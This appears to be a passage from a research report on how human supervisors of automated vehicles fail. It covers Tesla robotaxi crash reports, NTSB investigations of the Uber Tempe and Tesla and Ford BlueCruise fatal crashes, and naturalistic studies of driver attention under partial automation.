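The accounts took almost a year to appear. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that Tesla had been the only operator of automated driving systems to redact every narrative, and that it released all 17 in May 2026. They cover July 2025 to March 2026, and a monitor was present each time. Based on Electrek's summaries, the crashes divide roughly as follows:

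- In seven, another road user hit the robotaxi while it was stationary or creeping forward.
- In five, the automation drove into something that was not moving: a metal chain, a trailer hitch, a wooden pole, a curb and a parked tow truck.
- In two, a remote operator was driving.
- The other three involved a dog that ran into the road, a car reversing the wrong way in a parking lot, and a punctured tyre.

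Before the release, Fortune (2026) described one of the July 2025 crashes as a right turn into an SUV at 2 miles per hour, with a victim in hospital. But according to the released narrative, the SUV ran into the back of the robotaxi, and the monitor later reported pain and sought medical evaluation.

The five collisions with stationary objects are the crashes most likely to involve a missed intervention by the monitor. They happened at 1 to 18 miles per hour and caused only property damage. Electrek's summaries of these crashes include no mention of a monitor trying to stop the car, but a monitor might have tried too late or been unable to see a low obstacle.

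It also matters whether the monitor had a brake pedal, because a monitor without pedals could notice a trailer hitch in good time and still have only limited means of avoiding it. Accounts differ on where monitors sat. Nebot and Berrio Perez place them in the passenger seat, away from the wheel and pedals. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026), a TechCrunch report, puts the monitor behind the wheel in both crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* repeats this. In both cases the monitor called for remote help when the car got stuck or needed directions. A person at the wheel could presumably have driven the car out, so the calls fit the passenger seat somewhat better. But Tesla may have used both seating arrangements, or told monitors not to drive.

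Tesla began removing monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of the company, counts 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal file by late November. Nineteen happened with a monitor in the front seat and 24 in driverless cars. AutoGuide also counts 43 and reports a median pre-crash speed of 1 mile per hour.

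### Crashes under remote operators

Tesla told lawmakers that its remote operators may drive a car at less than 10 miles per hour, for example to move it out of a compromising position. Motorhead counts five crashes in which one was driving. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays a separate count by Electrek, also arrives at five:

| Date | City | What the robotaxi hit | Operator field marked "remote" |
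|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Metal fence, at 8 mph | No |
| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barricade, at 9 mph | No |
| May 2026 | Houston | Tree stump | Yes |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV, at about 0.4 mph | Yes |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster, at about 1 mph | Yes |

Both counts come from the same federal releases, so their agreement suggests that five is a correct reading of the filings, but it doesn't show that Tesla reported every such crash. Searching only the operator field would find three of the five, because Tesla mentioned the remote operator in the first two cases only in the narratives. While the narratives were redacted, the public could not have known that a person was driving.

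Motorhead objects that Tesla marked its automation as engaged in all five crashes. The reporting rules may explain this, since they cover any crash in which the automation was on at any point in the previous 30 seconds. Even so, a researcher who took that field literally would blame the software for what a human driver did.

These errors differ from a supervisor's usual error because the automation had generally stopped or could not proceed, which is safe in most places, and the operator then drove the car into something. In the first two crashes, the monitor in the car was in effect supervising the remote operator, and that supervision also failed. The fence crash caused a minor injury.

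Tesla does not disclose how often remote operators take over, as Electrek (2026) noted after the Houston crash, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate or tell whether five crashes is many or few. Motorhead found no crash under a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. This is weak evidence about the operators' skill, because Waymo says its remote staff only advise the software. According to UA.News, Waymo's nearest equivalent to remote driving is a tool for moving a blocked car forward at up to 2 miles per hour, which it had used only in training.

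### Comparing crash rates

Researchers need mileage to turn crash counts into rates, and it mostly comes from the manufacturers. Tesla has published safety figures since 2018. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database (2021), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, claimed that Teslas on Autopilot were approaching a tenth of the average vehicle's chance of an accident. Motorhead cites a more recent claim of nine times fewer major collisions with Full Self-Driving.

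The main objection is that the baseline covers a different mix of roads. For years Tesla recommended Autopilot only for freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Suppose that freeways have one crash per million miles and other roads have three. An average driver who does 30% of their miles on freeways would have 2.4 crashes per million miles. A system that has no effect on safety, but does 95% of its miles on freeways, would have 1.1, and so would look more than twice as safe. Differences in the age of the drivers and the cars can distort the comparison in the same way.

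The definition of a crash can distort the comparison more. NHTSA found that Tesla largely receives data only on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and that Tesla's published rates typically count those crashes. Only 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States involve an airbag deployment. Comparing a fleet's airbag crashes with the national rate of all police-reported crashes would therefore make an average fleet look about 5.6 times as safe as it is. Comparing Teslas with Autopilot on and off avoids this mismatch, but it doesn't correct for the different roads on which the two modes are used. Drivers can also switch the system off when conditions get difficult, so the hardest miles count as manual driving.

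Trends in the rates are also hard to interpret. Motorhead reports that in the first nine months of 2026, Teslas using driver assistance had 414 airbag crashes off the highway, up 186% on a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160%. The blog argues that crashes grew faster than miles and points to city driving, whose share of miles with Full Self-Driving rose from 36% to 42%. That shift can't explain much, because it would raise the overall crash rate by only about 7% even if a city mile were three times as dangerous as a highway mile. If the rate rose by more than that, the automation, its supervisors or the reporting must have changed.

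Insurance claims and police records give researchers a baseline that manufacturers don't control. Researchers can compare cars of the same model with and without partial automation, which removes many differences between vehicles. But the records usually show what equipment a car has and seldom show whether it was on. If owners use a system for 20% of their miles and it prevents a quarter of the crashes in those miles, total crashes fall by 5%. An effect that small is easy to miss among differences between the people who buy the feature and those who don't.

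The robotaxi crash rate is also hard to compare with a human baseline, because the two count different kinds of crashes. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, cites Electrek's estimate of one crash per 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 paid miles. *Tesla Robotaxis crashing at four times the rate of human drivers* compares this with Tesla's own benchmark for human drivers, a minor crash every 229,000 miles. But the federal order covers contacts as slight as a tyre touching a curb at 2 miles per hour, which human drivers rarely report. The true ratio is probably lower than four, though the available figures don't show by how much.

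Sources also disagree on driverless mileage. Motorhead puts it at nearly 2 million miles through September 2026, while AutoGuide reports Tesla's claim of 3.11 million by mid-October, with no injuries. But The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from Dallas in September in which a robotaxi drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour and a rider claimed to have sought medical care. This is probably the driverless hospitalisation that Motorhead lists for that month. Tesla may be leaving out unconfirmed injuries, whereas the federal form includes alleged ones.

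### From crash rates to the miss rate

Based on Motorhead's mileage figures, Tesla's driverless cars crashed about once every 80,000 miles, less often than the cars with monitors, which crashed once every 57,000 miles. The rate was probably lower because the software improved and Tesla removed monitors first where the cars drove best, rather than because monitors caused crashes. If the software and routes had stayed the same, the change in crash rate would have shown how many crashes the monitors had been preventing. Many of the crashes also involved other people hitting a stationary car, which no monitor could have prevented.

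The five collisions with stationary objects give a more direct estimate. All five happened by the end of January 2026, when the fleet had driven roughly 800,000 paid miles. If each was a missed intervention, the monitors let through one damaging failure every 160,000 miles. This is the product $f \times m$, the rate of needed interventions multiplied by the miss rate, and many values of $m$ fit it:

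- If the software needed help once every 1,000 miles, there were 800 needed interventions, and the monitors missed 0.6% of them.
- If it needed help once every 20,000 miles, there were 40, and the monitors missed 12.5%.

Both figures are minimums because the file omits missed errors that did no damage. The crash reports don't count the times a monitor stepped in, so they fit both cases equally well.

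## Investigations of individual crashes

Crash reports seldom show what the supervisor was doing before impact, but investigators can sometimes reconstruct it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates selected transport accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. Its investigators use vehicle logs, phone records and sometimes video of the driver, so they can describe a single missed intervention in far more detail than any crash database provides.

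### Tempe, March 2018

The most detailed account of a test driver's failure is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber prototype, a modified Volvo SUV, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The test driver was alone in the vehicle, which had been driving itself for 19 minutes.

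| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Automation | Test driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the SUV's path | Has just looked down at the centre console |
| 5.2 | 45 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, static object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 45 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the SUV's path | Looking down |
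| 1.5 | 44 | Reclassifies her as unknown and partly in the SUV's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 | Predicts a collision; starts a one-second delay before any emergency response | Looks up at about this point |
| 0.2 | 41 | Ends the delay, sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | 39 | Disengages | Steers left |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

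The software had detected the pedestrian in good time but kept predicting that she would stay out of the SUV's lane, although she was walking steadily towards it. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. The SUV came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and from then on the pedestrian was in the area a driver normally scans. The NTSB estimated that a driver who began braking hard within 1.9 seconds of that point could have stopped in time. This estimate looks conservative. It seems to subtract the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the 3.9 available, but a braking car covers less ground in that time than a car at constant speed. Based on the NTSB's figures for speed and grip, full braking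 1.1 seconds before impact would have been just enough, leaving the driver about 2.8 seconds to react.

But she was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The inward-facing camera showed her looking down for 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. Her longest look away, 26.5 seconds, came on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the vehicle's tablet just before impact, but the tablet's logs showed no interaction.

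About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system alerted her that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, even though the show was already streaming. As with the reaction times in California's early filings, her quick response to an alert did not show that she would notice a problem without one.

### Uber's missing safeguards

Uber had designed the automation to leave emergencies largely to the test driver. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or building up the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed, the software did nothing for one second. Uber intended the delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms and give the driver time to take over, but the vehicle did not alert the driver when the delay began. If braking within those limits could still prevent the collision after the delay, the software braked.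 Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even when harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

The limits on braking probably mattered more than the delay. If the software had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact and built up the force at the permitted rate, it would have slowed the SUV by only about 8 miles per hour. Immediate braking at the full force available on that road might have been just enough to stop it.

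The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had both switch off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between the two systems' commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course and found that a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. The conflict between the systems could be fixed, since Uber changed its radar frequency after the crash and kept Volvo's system on.

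Uber had also reduced its crews from two people to one in the autumn of 2017. The second person had sat in the passenger seat and logged events on a laptop. Uber gave that job to the driver, who used a simpler tablet. It told investigators that the change let it put more test vehicles on the road. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the driver more to do and removed a safeguard. The driver would have been much less likely to stream television with someone sitting beside her, though a colleague looking at a laptop might also have missed the pedestrian.

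The driver's work record contained no warning signs. She had completed at least three weeks of training in the classroom, on a closed course and on public roads, similar to the programme AVSC later recommended. On the closed course, Uber used motorised dummies to prepare drivers for jaywalkers. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no reprimands and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. Uber had video of its drivers but rarely reviewed it, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked hers.

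The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

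### Four crashes by car owners

Owners using partial automation have missed hazards in similar ways. In 2020, the NTSB published reports on two fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two more involving Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways as long as they keep watching the road.

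| Crash | Speed at impact | Driver's final input | Driver monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Mountain View, California, March 2018 | 71 mph | No hands detected on the wheel for the last 6 seconds | Hands detected for 34 of the last 60 seconds |
| Tesla, Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | 69 mph | No hands detected for nearly 8 seconds | No alert, because too little time had passed |
| Ford, San Antonio, Texas, February 2024 | 75 mph | No braking or evasive steering in the last 5 seconds | Alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact, then rated attentive |
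| Ford, Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, March 2024 | 72 mph | No braking or evasive steering in the last 5 seconds | Alert 26 seconds before impact, then rated attentive |

Ford's recorders kept only the last five seconds of pedal and steering data before impact, so the drivers may have been inactive for longer. The Teslas used force on the steering wheel as a measure of attention. This measure could not show whether a driver with a hand on the wheel was looking at the road, or whether a driver with no hands on it was about to act.

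In Mountain View, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into the wedge-shaped area between the highway and an exit. With no car ahead, it sped up and hit a barrier, killing the driver. He had probably been playing a game on his phone. He had told his family that the car had steered towards the same barrier before, but knowing about the fault did not ensure that he was ready for it. The NTSB named Autopilot's steering and the driver's lack of response in the probable cause, and Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

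The Delray Beach driver had switched on Autopilot about 10 seconds before his Model 3 passed under the trailer of a truck crossing the highway. The NTSB blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also faulted Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, which it was not designed to handle, and NHTSA for not checking safeguards against such use. The finding of overreliance is an inference, because the car did not record where the driver was looking. He may have seen the truck and expected the car to brake.

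The drivers' gaze is much better documented for the Ford crashes. The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's screen when he hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane, killing its driver. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time and at the road for no more than 0.4 seconds in total. The monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

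Ford had set the system to warn a driver who looked away for five seconds without a break, but a single forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver could look away for just under five seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, watching the road only about 4% of the time. At 75 miles per hour, the car would travel roughly 160 metres each time the driver looked away.

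In Philadelphia, the driver-monitoring system classified the driver, with high confidence, as watching the road throughout the last five seconds before impact. An image taken two seconds before impact shows her facing forward and holding a dark object about level with the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using her phone. The agency's tests showed that the system could not distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at an object in front of it. She was also drunk, which the system was not designed to detect, and driving 27 miles per hour over the limit in a work zone. She hit a stopped car, which then struck another in front of it. The crash killed the drivers of both of those cars.

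The NTSB named the driver's impairment, distraction and overreliance as the probable cause in Philadelphia, with her speed and Ford's weak speed controls as contributing factors. Ford offered a cruise control that followed the speed limit, but drivers did not have to use it with BlueCruise, and they could set it as much as 20 miles per hour over the limit. The car's map still gave the limit as 55 miles per hour instead of the work zone's 45, so if she had used this cruise control and it had relied on the map, it would have allowed 75. Ford's recorders did not show whether she had it on.

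The NTSB blamed the San Antonio crash on the driver's distraction and overreliance on the automation. It listed the car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor, along with the Honda's position in the lane, which may have been due to its driver being drunk.

In both Ford crashes, other drivers had just avoided the stopped vehicles. In San Antonio, a woman controlling her own speed saw the Honda and changed lanes faster than usual, but without jerking the wheel. In Philadelphia, a driver swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit a barrier. An attentive driver could therefore probably have avoided the Honda fairly easily, while the Philadelphia hazard was difficult to avoid even for someone who saw it.

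### Las Vegas, November 2017

An attentive supervisor can also fail because the vehicle is hard to control. In Las Vegas, a self-driving shuttle carrying an attendant and several passengers approached a truck that was reversing into an alley. The shuttle stopped as designed, but the truck kept coming and hit it at low speed, injuring no one.

The attendant had seen the truck and pressed the emergency stop button, but the handheld controller he needed to move the shuttle out of the way was in a closed storage space. In its 2019 report, the NTSB blamed the truck driver, who had expected the shuttle to stop farther back, and listed as a contributing factor that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control. Of the four steps in an intervention, he completed the first two, noticing and understanding the problem, but could not easily carry out the last, so more training in vigilance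 would not have helped him. Tesla's robotaxi monitors may have had a similar problem when they sat away from the pedals.

### Patterns across the cases

None of the supervisors in the five fatal crashes got a useful warning of the collision. Uber's alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. In Philadelphia, the Ford requested a collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds, and the San Antonio driver, also in a Ford, recalled no alert. Neither Tesla warned its driver of the obstacle. The Ford drivers did get earlier alerts about where they were looking, but not about anything in the road.

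The developers also knew which hazards their automation handled badly. Uber trained its drivers to expect jaywalkers, whose paths the software it was testing could not predict. Ford designed its cruise control so that, above 65 miles per hour, it would not slow for vehicles it had only ever detected as stationary, because it might otherwise brake for signs and bridges. Its emergency braking was also unlikely to respond at those speeds at night. In the Philadelphia crash, the sensors registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, but with a confidence of zero, and the brakes required at least five to engage. Ford's design sensibly aimed to avoid false alarms, but it left stopped vehicles on fast highways almost entirely to the driver, and the manual did not mention the 65-mile-per-hour threshold. Tesla had a precedent for the Delray Beach crash, because one of its owners had died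 under a crossing truck in Williston, Florida, in 2016.

Distraction was often visible well before the crash. The Tempe driver looked down throughout her trip. The San Antonio driver got two alerts in half a minute, and the Philadelphia driver got one a minute after starting hands-free driving. A system that added up glances away from the road over several minutes, or a supervisor who reviewed the video, might have detected the first two drivers' distraction before they met a hazard. The NTSB recommended that Ford track accumulated glances. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and reported the event to a manager.

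The NTSB may find inattention more easily than misplaced trust because inattention leaves better evidence. Streaming records and gaze logs can show that a driver was not watching. A driver who watches a truck while waiting for the car to brake leaves almost the same steering and braking data as one who never looked up. Inattention may therefore account for a smaller share of supervisors' failures than these cases suggest.

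### The dispute over blame

The argument for calling these crashes operator errors is that the supervisors did not do their main job. Uber banned phone use, and the Tempe driver chose to watch television anyway. For the cars in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, Ford instructed drivers in the manual to keep their eyes on the road. Prosecutors have also mostly pursued the drivers. They declined to charge Uber over the Tempe crash, and Newsday reported that the Philadelphia driver faced charges of DUI homicide and that no trial date had been set.

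Ford's response also relied on the difference between a malfunction and a driver's mistake. A spokesperson told CNN, in a story carried by KVIA, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". But the monitoring system was not broken when it rated a distracted driver attentive, and Ford's statement does not answer the NTSB's main criticism, which was that the system had worked as designed and the design was inadequate.

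The argument for blaming design and management is that the failures were predictable. People get worse at monitoring automation as it gets more reliable, a tendency researchers call automation complacency. The NTSB cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation and shipping, and describes the Tempe driver's distraction as a typical effect. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He thought Uber's managers had also become complacent, because they removed the second crew member when testing seemed to be going well.

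One way to weigh these arguments is to ask whether another person in the same seat would probably have done the same. Uber rarely checked whether drivers followed its phone rules, yet it caught 18 others breaking them between April 2017 and February 2018, so the problem was not confined to one person. That doesn't make streaming a show for a whole trip normal or excusable. The San Antonio driver's behaviour seems more ordinary, because he was glancing at directions on the car's own screen, and better monitoring could have interrupted him. The Philadelphia driver chose to drive drunk and far above the speed limit, so design explains less of her crash, although a stricter speed control could have reduced the harm.

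Official findings do not settle the dispute. The NTSB does not assign fault, and it lists causes in no obvious order. At Mountain View, it named the automation's steering error first. At Tempe, the software misclassified a pedestrian for more than five seconds, yet the NTSB listed that error as neither the probable cause nor a contributing factor. It expected a prototype to fail and criticized Uber for not managing the risk. The press release on the Ford crashes was titled "NTSB Finds Automation Overreliance Contributed to Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes", but "overreliance" can mean a driver's carelessness or a predictable effect of the product. In Senate testimony about Tempe, the NTSB said that most road deaths "can be directly linked to human error", but a statistic like this can hide design's part in the error.

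The design and management account is more useful for preventing further crashes, and it does not require excusing the driver. A developer cannot select only drivers who never get distracted, but it can keep emergency braking on, review its videos and stop a 0.2-second glance from resetting an alert.

### Why the cases do not give a rate

The NTSB investigates only failures, usually ones that kill someone or involve new technology. Like crash files, its reports leave out successful interventions and distracted drivers who met no hazard. The cases can show how supervision fails and can disprove claims such as "trained test drivers do not watch television while supervising", but they cannot show how often supervisors fail to intervene when they should.

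Which failures investigators learn about also depends partly on luck. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. The San Antonio car's main automation recorder had saved nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power, so investigators could not check what the sensors had detected or see images of the road ahead.

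Uber had some of the data needed to calculate a miss rate. Its vehicles had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, covering roughly 560,000 miles. Whenever a driver took over, the tablet showed a button marked "Critical" for reporting potentially hazardous situations. Counting those reports and checking them against video would have given a rough number of successful interventions, but not of missed ones.

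The 18 drivers caught using phones do not provide a rate of distraction either, because Uber kept records only of the checks that found a violation. It also usually checked after someone had reported a problem, which would make violations look more common than they were among all drivers.

Even the Tempe driver's own record leaves the risk of distraction unclear, because it does not show how often she watched television on her 73 autonomous trips around the route. She may have watched on every trip, including dozens without a fatal crash, or only on the night she killed someone. Uber's inward-facing cameras could have shown which was closer to the truth, but the NTSB found no sign that anyone at Uber had watched her earlier footage.

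## Recordings of everyday driving with partial automation

Naturalistic studies record ordinary trips, so unlike crash investigations, which start from a failure, they also capture good supervision and lapses that had no consequences. They are the best public source on what owners do while a car steers itself, but researchers disagree about whether they show that drivers stay vigilant.

### How a naturalistic study works

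*MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017), which describes one of the larger projects, uses "naturalistic" to mean driving without the constraints of a strict experimental design. Researchers fit cars with cameras and recorders, then let people drive as usual for several days to several years. The cameras typically film the driver's face, the cabin and the road ahead. The recorder copies data from the car's internal network, such as speed, steering, pedal use and whether the automation is on.

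People or software then mark, for each moment of the video, whether the driver is looking at the road, the mirrors, the instruments, or down towards their lap or the screen in the centre of the dashboard. Researchers use these marks to calculate how often the driver looks away and for how long.

Coding depends on judgement, and a coder who knows that the automation is on may be quicker to see a driver as inattentive. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, guarded against this by taping over the part of the monitor that showed the automation's status. Their coders marked the driver's behaviour first, then removed the tape and marked when the automation was on. More than half of the videos had at least two coders.

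Most studies compare each driver's behaviour under automation with the same driver's manual driving. This controls for differences between people, such as a habit of texting, but not for differences between situations, because drivers choose when to switch the automation on.

### Autopilot drivers in the MIT study

In an informal study in the early 2010s, Google let employees commute on highways in its self-driving prototypes while cameras recorded them. The company, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, said some of them had stopped watching the road. It gave anecdotes rather than a count of lapses per mile, so the trial does not show how often this happened.

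Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT reported a much more reassuring result in 2019. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, they examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations". Several people judged each situation until they agreed, and in every case they concluded that the driver had anticipated it or responded in time.

The researchers called this functional vigilance. According to The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, the term covers a driver's ability both to detect critical signals and to choose when to drive manually and when to supervise. A driver who takes over before a difficult stretch of road therefore counts as vigilant, even if Autopilot would have handled it.

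In *MIT Study*, a Slashdot reader, Rei, gives more of the paper's figures. The drivers covered 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them (34.8%) on Autopilot. Rei's count of tricky situations is slightly lower, at 8,682. Drivers anticipated 90.6% of them and responded quickly to another 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% fell under "other", and none involved a slow response or a missed detection.

By the rule of three, no misses in 8,729 situations would put the upper bound on the miss rate at about 0.034%, or one in 2,900, but only if every tricky situation needed an intervention, which is very unlikely. When a driver anticipates a problem and takes over before it develops, nobody finds out whether harm would have followed. Drivers reacted quickly, rather than in anticipation, in only about 390 of the situations. Counting only those raises the bound to about 0.77%, or one in 130, and some of those reactions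 may also have been unnecessary.

Tricky situations came up about once every 13 miles on Autopilot. Rei reports that the paper gives this as one reason for the good result: drivers met Autopilot's limits so often that they had little chance to trust it too much. A commenter under Rei's post, who claimed to have taken part, had learned that Autopilot handled hill crests poorly, and watched for stopped cars, construction zones and exits. This implies, worryingly, that better automation would give drivers less of this practice. Most of the miles came from older versions of Autopilot, so the result may not transfer to newer systems that complete most trips without help.

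The Drive also criticized how MIT found its drivers. People who borrowed an MIT car had passed a criminal background check and a review of their driving record, and had more training than a typical buyer gets. Owners who drove their own Teslas had volunteered through flyers, social networks, forums and word of mouth. The writer argued that Tesla fans, some of whom own shares in the company, would probably drive carefully for a study of its best-known feature. He disclosed that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter, but the objection doesn't depend on his opinion of Fridman. The MIT team acknowledged that its sample included tech-savvy owners and no teenagers, and that problems might appear over longer periods.

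The Drive also pointed out that the recordings contained no crashes. This is unsurprising over 112,500 miles. If human drivers have one minor crash every 229,000 miles, as Tesla assumes in its benchmark, an average driver would have about a 60% chance of driving that far without one.

### Longer glances away from the road

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando et al., 2021) analysed where drivers looked in 290 cases where they switched Autopilot off on highways in non-critical conditions. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time and made fewer of the off-road glances that help with driving. Their most frequent and longest off-road glances were unrelated to driving and went down or to the centre of the dashboard. Of these glances, 22% lasted more than two seconds.

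Ebel, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements*, report that this share was 425% higher than in manual driving, which implies that it was about 4% without Autopilot. They note that earlier research links off-road glances of more than two seconds to a higher crash risk. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 58 metres in two seconds.

Drivers seem to start looking away from the road and taking their hands off the wheel as soon as they switch on partial automation, rather than gradually as they get bored. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* followed 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. Immediately after they switched Autopilot on, their glances down and to the centre of the dashboard rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Some drivers may relax because the car has taken over, while others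 may switch Autopilot on because they already want to look at something. Camera footage doesn't show which motive a driver had. The difference matters because, if drivers would have looked at their phones anyway, the automation may be making a bad habit safer.

Longer glances also occur in cars other than Teslas. Ebel and colleagues studied 10,139 sequences of touchscreen use in more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles, which employees drove for testing, transfers and leisure. Their average glance at the screen was 20% longer under partial automation than in manual driving, and the odds of a glance longer than two seconds were 3.6 times as high. The researchers adjusted for speed and road curvature, so a preference for automation on fast, straight roads probably doesn't explain the result. But only 714 of the sequences involved partial automation, and the team discarded any sequence during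 which the level of automation changed, so the study includes no takeovers.

*Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, which Virginia Tech conducted for the federal regulator, NHTSA, provides another large sample. In the study, 120 drivers each borrowed one of ten cars for four weeks. Together they drove 216,585 miles, including 70,384 with the car controlling both steering and speed. Ebel and colleagues cite a separate Virginia study in which drivers using partial automation spent less time with their eyes on driving-related tasks. As an exception, they cite Noble and colleagues, who found no significant difference in the average length of off-road glances.

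The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, studied whether such habits grow with experience. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) defined disengagement as handling electronics or taking hands off the wheel. Cooper and colleagues cite work by Reagan among several studies in which drivers were more likely to do other tasks when automation was on.

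The institute's later research on attention reminders suggests that drivers learn to answer the alerts sooner, so fewer alerts escalate. It also suggests that, over time, drivers spend more time looking away from the road and doing other things, which triggers more first alerts.

### A control day without automation

Drivers tend to use automation when driving is easy, which is also when they are most likely to pick up a phone. Comparing automated with manual driving can therefore show more phone use under automation even if the automation does not cause it.

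Suppose half of a commute is easy and half is hard. A driver texts for 10% of the easy time and 2% of the hard time, whether or not automation is on, and uses automation for 90% of the easy time and 30% of the hard time. The driver would then text for 8% of the automated time and 3% of the manual time, so automation would appear to nearly triple texting. But the driver would text for 6% of the whole commute with or without automation.

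Cooper and colleagues added control days to an otherwise naturalistic study. They lent cars with partial automation to 30 commuters around Salt Lake City for six to eight weeks and told them not to use the automation on one random day each week. Coders compared control days with days of similar weather on which drivers could choose whether to use it. They coded 297 hours of interstate driving, 124 of them with the automation on.

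| Behaviour with automation on | Compared with driving they chose to do manually | Compared with the control day |
|---|---|---|
| Visible fatigue | More | No significant difference |
| Text messaging | More | No significant difference |
| All secondary tasks together | More | No significant difference |
| Listening to the radio | More | More |

The control day's averages mostly fell between those for automated and voluntary manual driving, as in the made-up example. This is good evidence that some of automation's apparent effect on distraction comes from drivers choosing when to use it. The researchers also observed that drivers used automation less in bad weather, heavy traffic or construction zones.

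The study had only 30 drivers, which may be too few to detect a moderate effect of automation, so it doesn't rule one out. Its comparison is also still imperfect, because it sets the stretches that drivers chose to automate against the whole control day. Comparing two whole days, one with automation allowed and one without, would remove that mismatch. The coders also timed activities such as texting, not individual glances. Drivers might text for the same total time under automation but look down longer at each glance, which would reconcile this study with the Mercedes and Tesla results.

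Drivers who received warnings about their hands or eyes received them more often as the weeks passed. The rate varied from one warning every half hour to almost two a minute, and some drivers treated the warnings as a nuisance and touched the wheel just to silence them. Texting was rare in the first week and much more common afterwards, with or without automation. Drivers may have been more careful at first because of the cameras, in which case short studies would make them look more careful than they are.

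### The seconds after a takeover

The newest recordings come from drivers who equipped their own cars. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The drivers used openpilot, a driver-assistance system that can either control the car or only record while the factory system controls it. About two-thirds of the takeovers were from factory systems. Each clip lasts 20 seconds, with the disengagement in the middle.

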